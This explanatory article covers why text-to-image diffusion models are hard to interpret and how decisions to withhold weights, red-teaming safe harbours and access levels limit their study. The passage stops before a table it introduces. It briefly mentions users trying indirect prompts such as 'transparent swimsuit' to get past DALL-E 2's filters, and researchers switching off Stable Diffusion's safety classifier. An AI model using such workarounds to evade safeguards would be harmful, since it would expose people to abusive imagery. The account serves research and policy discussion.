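# Why large text-to-image diffusion models are hard to interpret, and how ethical concerns limit their analysis

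## How a text-to-image diffusion model turns words into a picture

Text-to-image diffusion models are neural networks that produce a picture from a written description, called the prompt. They start from random noise and remove it in steps until an image remains. Examples from 2022 include OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen, and Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released. Black Forest Labs, which employs several of Stable Diffusion's original designers, makes the FLUX models, which are also of this type.

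Engineers can describe exactly how a text-to-image diffusion model learns and runs, but they have much more trouble explaining a particular result, such as why the hat in a picture ended up on the monkey's head and not on the ground. Interpretability research looks for such explanations inside the network. Part of the difficulty is technical, and the rest comes from worries about abuse imagery, privacy, copyright and bias, which restrict what researchers may open, generate, measure and publish.

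The prompt "monkey with hat walking" is a good example to follow through a diffusion model. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) used it in *What the DAAM* to introduce DAAM, a method that draws a heat map of the image for each word of the prompt. They ran Stable Diffusion 2.0, which has 1.1 billion parameters, at ordinary settings of 512 by 512 pixels, 30 denoising steps and a guidance scale of 7.5 (explained in the section on guidance below).

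### From the prompt to the finished image

First, the text encoder, a language model, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Stable Diffusion takes its encoder from CLIP, a type of model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images to give a caption and its picture similar vectors. The encoder also mixes information between tokens, so the vector for "hat" ends up containing some information about "monkey". This complicates attempts to attribute part of the image to a single word.

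Next, a random number generator, initialized with the seed, fills a grid with random values, or noise. This grid is the latent, a compressed stand-in for the image. For a 512-by-512-pixel image, Stable Diffusion's latent measures 64 by 64 with four numbers at each point, for a total of 16,384 numbers, compared with 786,432 for the pixels.

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the compression to save computing time. Training a strong diffusion model directly on pixels often took hundreds of GPU days, and generating 50,000 images with one took about five days on a single A100 GPU. Most of that computation went into detail that no viewer would notice. Rombach and colleagues therefore first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image and the other restores it, and then ran the whole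 diffusion process on the compressed version.

The denoising network takes in the noisy latent, the current step number and the text vectors, and estimates the noise in the latent. A short routine called the sampler removes part of that estimated noise, and the slightly cleaner latent becomes the input for the next step. After 30 steps, the autoencoder's decoder converts the latent into a picture of the monkey in a single pass.

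### How the network learns to remove noise

Training runs the other way, from pictures to noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the procedure the form that most later work builds on. They take a clean training picture and spoil it by a known amount:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here x₀ is the clean picture (in Stable Diffusion, its latent), ε is random Gaussian noise of the same shape, t is the step number and xₜ is the mixture at that step. The number ᾱₜ, between 0 and 1, sets the proportions, and the mixture is almost all picture when ᾱₜ is near 1 and almost all noise when it is near 0. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and increased the variance of the noise added at each step from 0.0001 to 0.02. The multiplier on the picture then falls to about 0.006 by the last step, so almost none of the picture remains.

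The formula reaches any step directly, without working through the earlier ones. Training can therefore pick a picture, a step and a noise sample at random, mix them, and ask the network for the noise. The loss, which is the quantity that training drives down, is the squared error of the answer:

L = average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖²

The symbol ε̂ stands for the network's estimate and c for the text vectors, which Rombach and colleagues added to the original version. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between each number in the true noise and the corresponding number in the estimate. The average covers all the pictures, steps and noise samples drawn during training.

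Ho and colleagues had derived a more complicated loss from probability theory, with a different weight for each step. Dropping the weights gave better pictures. The FID score, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, fell from 13.51 to 3.17 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

This loss has no term for monkeys or hats. Any representation of hats develops because it reduces the network's error in predicting noise. Nobody chooses where that knowledge is stored or labels it, so an interpreter has to locate and label it afterwards.

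The model then repeats this noise estimate many times. In the original sampler, each step subtracts some of the estimated noise and adds a little fresh noise. Later samplers treat the path from noise to picture as a deterministic equation and need far fewer steps, so Tang and colleagues could use 30 instead of 1,000. With these samplers, the starting latent is the only source of randomness, so the same prompt and seed produce the same picture.

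Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use a variant called flow matching. The noisy latent lies on a straight line between picture and noise, xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε, with t running from 0 to 1, and the network learns to predict the direction of that line, ε − x₀, instead of the noise. Generation starts from noise and follows the predicted direction in reverse to reach a picture. Esser, Kulal and colleagues argued in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) that a straight path can in principle need fewer steps than a curved one.

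### Guidance

A model that only follows this recipe tends to treat the prompt as a loose suggestion. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, developed. During training they replace the condition (here, the caption) with an empty one at random, so that a single network learns to remove noise both with a prompt and without. During generation the network runs twice at each step, and the sampler exaggerates the difference. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) gives the rule in the form that most users meet:

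ε̃ = ε̂(∅) + s · (ε̂(c) − ε̂(∅))

The first estimate, ε̂(∅), comes from the empty caption, ε̂(c) comes from the prompt, and s is the guidance scale. Suppose that at one point of the latent the network estimates 0.10 without the prompt and 0.14 with it. At a scale of 7.5 the sampler uses 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.40, a value that neither pass produced. (Ho and Salimans write the same rule with a weight w, where s = 1 + w, so a scale of 7.5 is a weight of 6.5.)

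Raising the guidance scale improves individual images but makes the set less varied. Guidance also makes it harder to explain what the prompt did, because the prompt acts through the difference between two estimates, each from a separate pass through the network. Thirty guided steps therefore take 60 passes, and activations from the prompted passes are only half of the evidence. Ho and Salimans warn that guidance cannot in general be described as moving the latent towards whatever an internal classifier would label "monkey with hat", because for a real trained network there need not be any classifier whose gradient matches the guided direction.

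### Two designs for the denoising network

Early versions of Stable Diffusion use a U-Net as the denoising network. Its first half shrinks the latent through a series of convolutional blocks, which process each point together with its neighbours, and its second half enlarges the result back to the original size. Text comes in through cross-attention layers along the way:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

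Each position in the latent has a query Q, and each token of the prompt has a key K and a value V. Multiplying queries by keys gives a score for every pair of position and token. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each key vector, keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to one. The position then receives a weighted average of the tokens' values. For example, a position where the hat is forming has one weight for "monkey", one for "hat" and one for each other token. Methods such as DAAM collect these weights.

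In cross-attention, the text vectors change the image positions but stay as the encoder produced them in every layer and at every step. Esser and colleagues considered this fixed text representation less than ideal and replaced the U-Net with a multimodal diffusion transformer, MM-DiT. It divides the latent into patches of two by two points, treats each patch as a token, and puts the image and text tokens in one sequence. In joint attention, every token can draw on every other token of either kind, so the text tokens also take up information from the image.

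FLUX.1, from August 2024, processes text and image through 57 blocks. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) describes 19 double-stream blocks, where text and image have separate weights and interact only in the attention step, followed by 38 single-stream blocks, where they share weights. At 512 by 512 pixels, the image takes up 1,024 positions and the text takes up 512, most of them padding when the prompt has four words. After the last block, the model discards the text positions and decodes the image positions (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, *FLUX.1 Kontext*, 2025).

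The model's running state has 3,072 numbers at each position. This comes to about 4.7 million numbers after every block and about 270 million over the 57 blocks of one denoising step, excluding intermediate results.

FLUX.1 has two text encoders, T5-XXL and CLIP. According to *NanoFLUX* (2026), T5-XXL has 5 billion parameters and CLIP has 120 million, compared with 12 billion for the transformer. T5 supplies one vector per token, while CLIP supplies a single vector for the whole prompt. The model adds the CLIP vector to its encoding of the step number and uses the result to adjust blocks throughout the transformer. The word "hat" can therefore affect the picture through the CLIP vector, and a map of the attention to the T5 tokens will not show that effect.

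Black Forest Labs released the weights of FLUX.1 without official technical documentation, so much of this detail comes from outsiders. In *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, Greenberg (2025) worked it out from the published source code.

Interpretability research also lags behind product releases. Mazur and colleagues published their analysis of FLUX.1 in June 2026. By then, FLUX.2 had replaced FLUX.1's two text encoders with one language model from the Mistral family, according to Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*. Qwen-Image, another recent model, was already taking its text vectors from a model trained on both language and images, according to *DiTailed* (2026). In July 2026, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026) announced a single model that learns from images, video and audio together. The company's *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) presents the newest image version, dated 3 December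 2026. It is an open question how far findings about FLUX.1 apply to a network that has also learned from video and audio.

### What an interpretation could mean

Someone who asks why the model drew this monkey with this hat may be after quite different things.

The simplest way to interpret how the model uses a prompt is to match each word to a part of the image. An attribution map shows this match as a heat map over the picture. The map for "hat" should cover the hat, but it is hard to say in advance what a correct map for "walking" looks like, since the word might belong to the legs, the whole animal or the ground under it.

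The question can also be about where the model stores its knowledge. The words "tail" and "fur" aren't in the prompt, but the monkey will probably have both, so knowledge of what monkeys look like must be stored somewhere in the weights. Researchers who ask this want to find the component that stores it, perhaps a few layers of the text encoder or of the denoising network, and ideally to edit the knowledge there.

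Researchers can also examine what was active inside the model while it generated the picture. A single number in an activation rarely means anything by itself, so they look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that represent something a person can name, such as fur or a round brim. They find these features using two kinds of auxiliary network, sparse autoencoders and transcoders.

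The question may instead be which training pictures shaped this hat, and whether it would look different if they had been missing. This is usually what artists and rights holders mean.

A researcher's access to the model determines which of these questions they can pursue. Studying components and features requires white-box access, the ability to read and change the model's internals, as does making attribution maps from attention weights. Black-box access only allows sending prompts and looking at the images that come back. Open weights give white-box access to anyone with suitable hardware. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) offers for download a model with a 5.6-billion-parameter image generator, and one build of the model runs on a consumer graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. Answering the question about sources also requires information about the training data. Stable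 Diffusion learned from LAION, a collection of some five billion captioned images with a published index. The makers of FLUX.1 have not disclosed its training data, so researchers cannot tell from the downloaded file alone whose pictures of hats it learned from.

### Correlation and intervention

If the attention map for "hat" is bright exactly where the hat is, the word's attention weights correlate with the object's position. This doesn't show whether reducing those weights would make the hat disappear, because the text encoder may have passed some of the information about "hat" to neighbouring tokens, and later layers may not use the attention step's output.

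An intervention tests the causal claim. The researcher changes something inside the network, generates the picture again from the same seed and compares the two. The seed must stay the same because a new one would change the picture even without the intervention. Mazur and colleagues, for example, multiply a feature's activation by a chosen factor, normally at every position and every step, and judge the effect on the finished image. A factor between zero and one weakens the feature, a factor above one strengthens it, and a negative factor reverses its contribution.

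Interventions can mislead too. A large enough change to almost any activation will damage the picture, so damage to a monkey is poor evidence that the feature represented monkeys. An intervention is informative when its effect is specific, such as changing the hat and leaving the rest of the scene the same. Mazur and colleagues therefore also count how often an intervention destroys the object it was meant to alter.

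A user with black-box access can change only the input, chiefly the prompt, and it is hard to change one part of an image this way without affecting the rest. Lee, Hoover and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Explainer*, an interactive teaching tool for Stable Diffusion, point out that small edits, even repeating the word "very", can transform an image. In one of their examples, adding "pixar character" to a prompt about a bunny made the style more cartoonish and left the pose alone, but users can't rely on edits having such limited effects. If removing "hat" from a prompt about a monkey also changes the monkey's face and the background, comparing the two images doesn't isolate the effect of the word.

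### Why these models resist analysis

Several features of the design make every one of these questions harder than its counterpart for a language model or an image classifier:

- The output is a whole picture, with no single token whose probability an analyst could trace back through the network.
- The same network runs at every step, so one set of weights does different work at different noise levels.
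- The internal states are continuous and run to millions of numbers, none of which comes with a label.
- Text encoder, denoising network and decoder act jointly, and a fault in the picture can begin in any of them.
- The result depends on the seed, so an explanation that fits one image may fail for the next one from the same prompt.

These obstacles have already ruled out some standard tools. One common way to explain an image classifier is to compute how its output responds to small changes in the input, which takes one backward pass through the network per output. Tang and colleagues found this infeasible for diffusion models because it would need a backward pass for every pixel across all the steps, and a 512-by-512-pixel image has 262,144 pixels. They also tried perturbing the input, but even minor perturbations produced significantly different images.

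The decoder is an often overlooked source of flaws in the picture. Batifol and colleagues compressed and restored 4,096 images with several autoencoders, with no generation in between. Stable Diffusion's original autoencoder reached a reconstruction score of 25.0 decibels and FLUX's reached 31.1. A higher score means the restored image is closer to the original, and a gain of six decibels cuts the squared error to roughly a quarter. Some of the smudged detail in an early Stable Diffusion picture therefore comes from the autoencoder rather than the prompt or the denoising, and an analysis that looks only at the U-Net would miss the cause.

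Tang and colleagues opened their 2022 paper by writing that large diffusion models "remain poorly understood, lacking interpretability analyses". They added that Google and OpenAI, citing ethical concerns, had kept the public from using Imagen and DALL-E 2 or obtaining their weights, "preventing effective white-box (or even blackbox) analysis". They studied Stable Diffusion because it was open. Access has to come before interpretation, because nobody outside Google could examine an attention weight inside Imagen, however good their method.

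## Model weights withheld on ethical grounds

In May 2022, Google Research described Imagen in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* but released neither the code nor a public demo. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) explained the decision in the paper's last section. They worried that people would use such a model for harassment and misinformation, but wrote much more about the training data and the biases Imagen learned from it.

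Google trained Imagen on about 460 million captioned images from its internal datasets and about 400 million from LAION-400M. It had filtered pornography and toxic language out of part of this data, but an audit of LAION-400M had found pornographic images, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Saharia and colleagues cited the audit when they judged Imagen unsuitable for public use "at this time". They also noted that people may not know their pictures are in such datasets, let alone have agreed to it. The text encoder was another likely source of bias, because it was trained on uncurated web text.

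The team also ran some small tests of the model itself. Imagen tended to depict people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. Its pictures of activities, events and objects also showed social and cultural biases. It was worse at drawing people than other things. Raters chose the more realistic of two pictures, one from Imagen and one a real photograph, so a perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time. They chose Imagen's about 39% of the time, and about 44% when the researchers left out prompts that mentioned people.

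Saharia and colleagues gave no figures for Imagen's social biases and left a thorough analysis to future work. They published the network sizes, training settings and some pseudocode, so another laboratory with enough computing power could build a similar model. But nobody outside Google could check the biases of Imagen itself, which depend on its trained weights. The team planned to look for a form of access that balanced "the value of external auditing" against the risks of unrestricted release.

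### OpenAI's staged access to DALL-E 2

OpenAI also withheld the weights of DALL-E 2 but let a growing number of people use the model. In February 2022, it invited 23 outside researchers to "red team" DALL-E 2, or search for flaws before release. One of their main suggestions was to start with trusted users only, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). The first users were about 400 OpenAI employees, board members, and hand-picked academics and artists, who could use the model only for non-commercial purposes.

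The early tests of DALL-E 2 showed problems much like Google's. Machine Learning Times' *DALL-E 2 Creates Incredible Images* reports that the model drew white men by default, sexualised women excessively and reinforced racial stereotypes.

*DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) announced in May that OpenAI would admit up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list. Users had already made more than 3 million images. OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations. That is fewer than 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 downloaded or shared images, not counting any that OpenAI failed to flag.

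OpenAI had also asked early users not to share photorealistic pictures that included faces, and to report problematic ones to the company. Jang believed these requests had limited the harm. They also meant that users who saw biased portraits were supposed to send them to OpenAI rather than share them publicly.

According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*, the service opened to a wider group as a beta in July 2022. During the earlier preview phase, OpenAI had changed how the service handled prompts like "firefighter", which describe a person without giving a race or gender. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reported that users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI applied this technique "at the system level". An outsider who counted faces before and after would have seen the improvement but could not have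 told from the pictures whether the model itself had become less biased.

With access to the training data, OpenAI could learn more about its models than outsiders could. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company removed violent and sexual images from the data and reweighted some of the rest. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, including many harmless pictures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*. To test the filter, OpenAI trained one version of GLIDE, the predecessor of DALL·E 2, on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. Filtering out sexual content reduced the number of women in the generated images, Vox reports. Outsiders could have noticed a shortage of women in the pictures, but they would have needed the data to trace it to the filter.

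### The release of Stable Diffusion

Stability AI chose a much more open approach in August 2022. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* offered the weights to researchers first, after a test in which more than 10,000 people were making 1.7 million images a day. According to ActuIA, this release went to about 1,000 researchers on 10 August, and the public release followed on 22 August. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew recount in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat* that the weights had leaked online a few days before the public release.

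Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two safeguards that came with the public version. One was a classifier that removed unwanted images, but users could adjust it or switch it off. The other was a licence, *CreativeML Open RAIL-M*, in which Rombach and Esser (2022) wrote that they wanted both open and responsible use of the model. The licence allows commercial use but prohibits a list of harmful uses, and anyone who passes the model on must include the licence. It leaves researchers free to inspect and modify the weights.

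Stable Diffusion needed only 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, so a researcher could run it on a good gaming computer. Tang and colleagues published their attention maps before the end of the year, without needing permission from Stability AI. Researchers could also disable the safety classifier and see what the model generated without it.

Google kept Imagen closed partly because of concerns about web-scraped data, including the LAION-400M dataset. Stable Diffusion was trained on images from LAION-5B, the much larger successor to LAION-400M. Outsiders could examine the model, and could also examine the index of its training images at least until LAION withdrew that dataset in December 2023.

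### What each level of access permits

There are several levels of access between a public website and a full release. *Structured Access for Third Party Research* classifies them for AI models in general, from repeated sampling up to inspecting the parameters. Its interviews with AI researchers showed that too little access often limits their work, and that the access they need varies greatly with the subject. For image generators, four levels matter most:

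| Access | Analyses that become possible | Analyses that stay impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Counting how often "a lawyer" comes out as a man; testing which requests the service refuses; looking for copies of well-known pictures | Changing one word while keeping the same starting noise; separating the model's behaviour from that of the filters around it |
| Prompts with seeds and settings | Comparing two prompts that start from the same noise; measuring the effect of the guidance scale or the number of steps | Drawing attention maps; changing an activation; finding the component that caused an error |
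| Weights | Drawing attention maps; intervening on components and features; fine-tuning; running the model without its safety filter | Finding out which training pictures shaped an image; measuring how much of the training set the model has memorised |
| Weights with training data | Searching systematically for memorised pictures; estimating the influence of training pictures; comparing bias in the outputs with bias in the captions | Confirming what the model would have drawn without certain pictures, unless the researcher can retrain it |

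Retraining is out of reach for most researchers. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on a cluster of 4,000 A100 processors over about a month.

Prompting a model reveals least about it where the company's filters are strongest. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes checks on the request, any uploaded images and the finished picture. OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. For sexual content, one of the two new models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, returned a harmless picture for 10.4% of the prompts and a forbidden one for 0.52%, and the system blocked the remaining 89.1%. An outsider who ran the same test would see no image for almost nine in ten prompts, and so would learn a lot about the filters but little about what the model can draw.

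Someone who downloads an open model can study it without filters, but can't learn from it what filters and prompt changes a company adds when it offers the same model as a service. An audit of a commercial product would therefore need access to the whole system, not only the weights.

### Closed and open models in late 2026

In 2022, the open model Stable Diffusion was about as good as the closed models. On Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which ranks models by people's choices between pairs of pictures, Stable Diffusion 2.1 scores 548 and DALL-E 2 scores 542, a difference well within the margin of error. Researchers who studied Stable Diffusion at that time were studying a model close to the best available.

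That is no longer true. At the end of September 2026, the top 17 models on the leaderboard were all closed models from OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Alibaba and ByteDance. The last column below uses the standard Elo formula to convert the difference in score into an expected result.

| Model | Weights | Rank of 165 | Score | How often people would prefer the top model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
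| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | Closed | 1 | 1195 | – |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | Open | 18 | 1035 | 72% |
| Z-Image Turbo | Open | 80 | 941 | 81% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | Open | 129 | 841 | 88% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Open | 130 | 839 | 89% |
| Stable Diffusion XL 1.0 | Open | 161 | 677 | 95% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Open | 162 | 548 | 98% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Open | 165 | 455 | 99% |

Interpretability papers mostly study models from the bottom half of this table. Tang and colleagues worked on Stable Diffusion 2.0, and Mazur and colleagues on FLUX.1. Older models are a sensible choice because they are smaller and come with tools and earlier results to build on. But this means there are two gaps, one between closed models and the best open ones, and another between the best open ones and those researchers have examined closely.

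Newer open models could narrow the second gap. FLUX 3 Image Klein came out in October, after this version of the leaderboard. In its own evaluations, Black Forest Labs ranks it first among open models, ahead of Qwen-Image-2.1, and 91 points above its older and larger FLUX.2 [klein] 9B. The older model scores 941 on the leaderboard, so if the improvement carried over, the new one would score about 1032, close to Qwen-Image-2.1 and still behind the 17 closed leaders. Black Forest Labs compared it with two closed models, neither from OpenAI or Google.

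Open-weight models have very different licences. CodeSOTA's *AI Image Generation Arena* (2025) lists Qwen-Image-2512 and Z-Image-Turbo under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Modell-News* that Alibaba then dropped Apache 2.0 for Qwen-Image-2.1. The new licence covers research, but commercial users need a separate one, according to a September 2026 report by gen-ai.news. Stability AI lets anyone use its models for research without charge and requires a paid licence only from commercial users with yearly revenues above $1 million. FLUX 3 Image Klein has its own licence, the FLUX Kommunity License. These restrictions mainly affect businesses. A university laboratory can study any of the models from Alibaba or Stability AI, but a company selling an auditing service built on Qwen-Image-2.1 might need Alibaba's permission.

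### Do findings on open models carry over to closed ones?

There is some evidence that findings about Stable Diffusion also apply to Imagen, whose weights are withheld. Hertz and colleagues, several of them at Google, found that Imagen's cross-attention linked words to areas of the picture. Tang and colleagues cite this as a reason for mapping attention in Stable Diffusion. The two models differ considerably. Imagen uses a T5 text encoder and produces a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, which two further diffusion models enlarge to 1,024 by 1,024. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP and works on a compressed latent. But both put text into a U-Net through cross-attention, so it is not very surprising that attention plays a similar role in each.

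Findings from an open model do not always apply to a withheld one, as research on memorisation shows. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) picked out the 500 pictures in Imagen's training data that differed most from the rest. They prompted the model with the captions and recovered three of the pictures almost exactly. The same test on 10,000 unusual pictures from Stable Diffusion's training data recovered none. Relying on Stable Diffusion as a guide to Imagen would therefore have led to an underestimate of this risk. The comparison was possible because some of the researchers worked at Google and had access to Imagen.

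It is often unclear whether the comparison makes sense for today's closed models. OpenAI does not disclose the architecture of its newest image models in their system card. In 2025 it described the image generator in GPT-4o as autoregressive, meaning it builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes text. If the newer models also work this way, findings about a particular denoising step may not apply to them.

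Outsiders can test whether a closed model makes the same mistakes as an open one by giving it the same prompts. Tang and colleagues found, for example, that Stable Diffusion would draw only one animal when asked for a giraffe and a zebra. If a closed model also leaves out an animal, the cause could be different, and if it draws both, it may still process the words in a similar way. Findings that follow from a shared design or training data probably carry over best. Claims about a specific layer or feature have to be checked again even when moving from one open model to another.

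### The case for withholding weights, and the replies

A company that hosts a model can close accounts, improve its filters or take the model offline, but it has no such control over weights that people have downloaded. Runway, one of the organisations behind Stable Diffusion, deleted its copy of version 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August 2024. Other users re-uploaded their copies, and Artificial Analysis still listed the model as available on the site two years later.

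Casper and colleagues compare misuse of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion in 2022. They knew of no clear case of someone getting DALL-E 2 to produce particularly offensive images. Reddit users said they had tried indirect prompts such as "transparent swimsuit" without success and had often lost their accounts. People soon used Stable Diffusion to make realistic pornography, and Reddit banned several forums devoted to it. New tools could fine-tune the model on three to five photographs of a specific person. The evidence about DALL-E 2 is partly anecdotal, but the difference between the two models is large and consistent with their safeguards.

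Casper and colleagues accept that such image generators were probably inevitable, but argue that a delay would have been worthwhile because regulation and safety work could have caught up. They also blame OpenAI for publishing enough about its method to help others build a similar model, even though it withheld the weights. The same objection applies to Google's paper on Imagen. Withholding the weights while publishing the method could only slow the misuse of such models.

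One objection to withholding weights is that secrecy also hides faults in the models. Google found biases in Imagen but published no measurements, and the public learned of the memorised pictures only because Google's own researchers looked for them. Four years later, OpenAI gives much more detail, including results for nine categories of forbidden content, but its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 has no results on how the models depict people of different genders or skin colours. OpenAI also chose the prompts and ran the tests itself. With prompts alone, outsiders can measure some of these biases but cannot find where in the model they come from.

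A second reply concerns motives, since a company that withholds its weights for ethical reasons also keeps competitors from using them. Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that some researchers had been excited to get DALL-E 2 out because they saw others catching up. Competition therefore influenced how OpenAI handled the model, in this case by giving it a reason to release the product quickly. In a more recent example, Alibaba released the weights of Qwen-Image-2.1 in September 2026 but kept those of the higher-ranked Qwen-Image-3.0, for which it charges $30 per 1,000 images.

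Companies' later actions are better evidence of why they withhold weights than their statements at the time. In 2022 Google considered Imagen unsuitable for public use. It has since sold access to Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 but kept their weights closed, so unsuitability for public use was evidently not the only reason for withholding weights. DALL-E 2 is an even clearer case, because it now ranks 163rd of 165 models, just below Stable Diffusion 2.1, which anyone can download. Releasing its weights would hardly help anyone make harmful pictures, yet OpenAI has not released them. Fear of misuse was a strong argument for withholding them in 2022 but can no longer explain much of why they remain closed, though there could still be other ethical reasons, such as private or copyrighted pictures that the model has memorised.

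Published weights cannot be recalled, which is a reason to withhold them whatever a company's motives are, so it is worth looking for ways to examine a model without publishing it. *Structured Access for Third Party Research* recommends "research APIs", which would give outsiders deeper access to a model that stays on the company's servers. For an image generator, a research API could return attention weights or let a researcher change an activation and see the new picture. The company would still decide who gets access and could see what they were testing, so researchers would be less independent than if they had the weights.

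### Terms of service and safe harbours

Researchers who test a closed model through its public service can lose their access, because looking for harmful outputs means writing prompts like those of someone who wants them. OpenAI suspended or banned DALL-E 2 users who entered too many suspicious prompts, and such a filter cannot easily distinguish these users from well-intentioned researchers. OpenAI's general terms of use have also prohibited reverse engineering its models and bypassing its safety measures. The image-generation company Midjourney banned Reid Southen, a film artist, after he published generated pictures that closely resembled scenes from films.

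*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed two protections for researchers who test AI models in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing problems. Companies would promise not to sue these researchers (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). Companies could let universities or other independent organisations decide who qualifies, so that they would not choose their own evaluators. The paper considered existing researcher access programmes too dependent on the companies to replace these protections.

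A year later, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed a system for handling flaws that researchers find. They drew on software security, where companies have long invited outsiders to report bugs. Researchers would report flaws in a standard format, companies would run disclosure programmes with legal protection, and shared infrastructure would pass reports to other developers whose models might have the same flaw. Passing on reports would be useful for image generators, since many of them share text encoders or training data.

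Researchers also tried to get protection from the US government. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and supporters of AI research asked for one that would cover testing models for bias and other harmful behaviour. In October 2024 the Librarian refused, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. The Register concluded that an exemption would not solve the researchers' difficulties, because they came from the companies' control over their own platforms and not from Section 1201; even with an exemption, a company could have banned an account for such testing.

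The refusal left researchers dependent on voluntary promises or new legislation. Even with a generous safe harbour, a company could not waive the criminal laws on abuse imagery, and protecting people who send prompts would not give them access to weights.

### Outside assessors

In autumn 2026, two leading AI companies gave outside evaluators much deeper access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six employees of METR, a nonprofit, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. This access has little bearing on image generation, since Anthropic has no image model on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard.

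OpenAI's embedded assessments could matter more. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce and Goodfire develop methods for looking inside models. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. It is unclear whether any of the agreements covers image models.

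OpenAI's priorities give some reason to doubt that the assessors will study its image models. Its framework for severe risks covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI tested two image models for the weapons and cyberattack risks by asking them to draw pictures containing written answers to technical questions, and neither reached its threshold for high risk. If the assessors concentrate on the same dangers, they will have little reason to study an image generator, and their work would not cover bias or memorisation.

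## Attention maps and what they leave out

DAAM draws a heat map for each word of a prompt. Tang and colleagues won a Best Paper Award for it at ACL 2023, a leading conference on language processing. Researchers still use such maps to interpret and edit images, according to *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026). The maps show fairly well where a word's object is in the picture, but it is much less clear that they show how the word led the model to put it there.

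### From attention weights to a heat map

DAAM collects the weights that a U-Net's cross-attention layers already compute. Tang and colleagues rejected a gradient method that would have needed about 7.9 million backward passes for a 512-by-512-pixel image over 30 steps.

Take the word "hat". Each cross-attention layer has several heads, which run the same attention calculation in parallel with different learned parameters. At each step, every head gives a small grid of weights for "hat". The deeper layers of the U-Net have coarser grids, so DAAM first enlarges all of them to the size of the image by bicubic interpolation, a standard way of resizing pictures smoothly. Then it adds them up:

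Dₖ(x, y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₗ F̃ᵢ,ⱼ,ₗ,ₖ(x, y)

Here F̃ is the enlarged grid for word k from layer i, step j and head l, and (x, y) is a pixel. The sum D is the heat map. To turn it into a definite outline, DAAM keeps only the pixels whose value reaches a chosen fraction τ of the map's maximum:

Dₖ(x, y) ≥ τ · max Dₖ

Suppose three pixels have the values 10, 5 and 3. With τ = 0.4 the cutoff is 4, so DAAM keeps the first two and drops the third.

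The values 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03 would give the same outline, because the cutoff depends on each map's own maximum. The outline therefore hides how much attention the word received in total. It also always contains at least one pixel, even if the word's object is missing from the picture. Adding up the maps across layers and steps hides when and where in the network the word received attention, although Tang and colleagues found that all layers and steps helped make the maps accurate.

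### Tests against outlines and human judgement

Tang and colleagues tested the maps by using DAAM for segmentation, which means outlining the objects in a picture. They generated one set of pictures from captions in COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. For a second set, they swapped the nouns in those captions at random to get odd scenes that the model probably didn't have in its training data. Annotators then outlined the objects by hand. A December 2022 preprint used 100 pictures per set. The published version used 500, and DAAM's scores changed by about two to four points.

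The score is the intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and hand-drawn outlines divided by the total area they cover together. Two outlines of equal size that share 77% of their pixels score about 63%. The table gives average scores in percent from the published version, first for the 80 kinds of object that COCO labels and then for all nouns.

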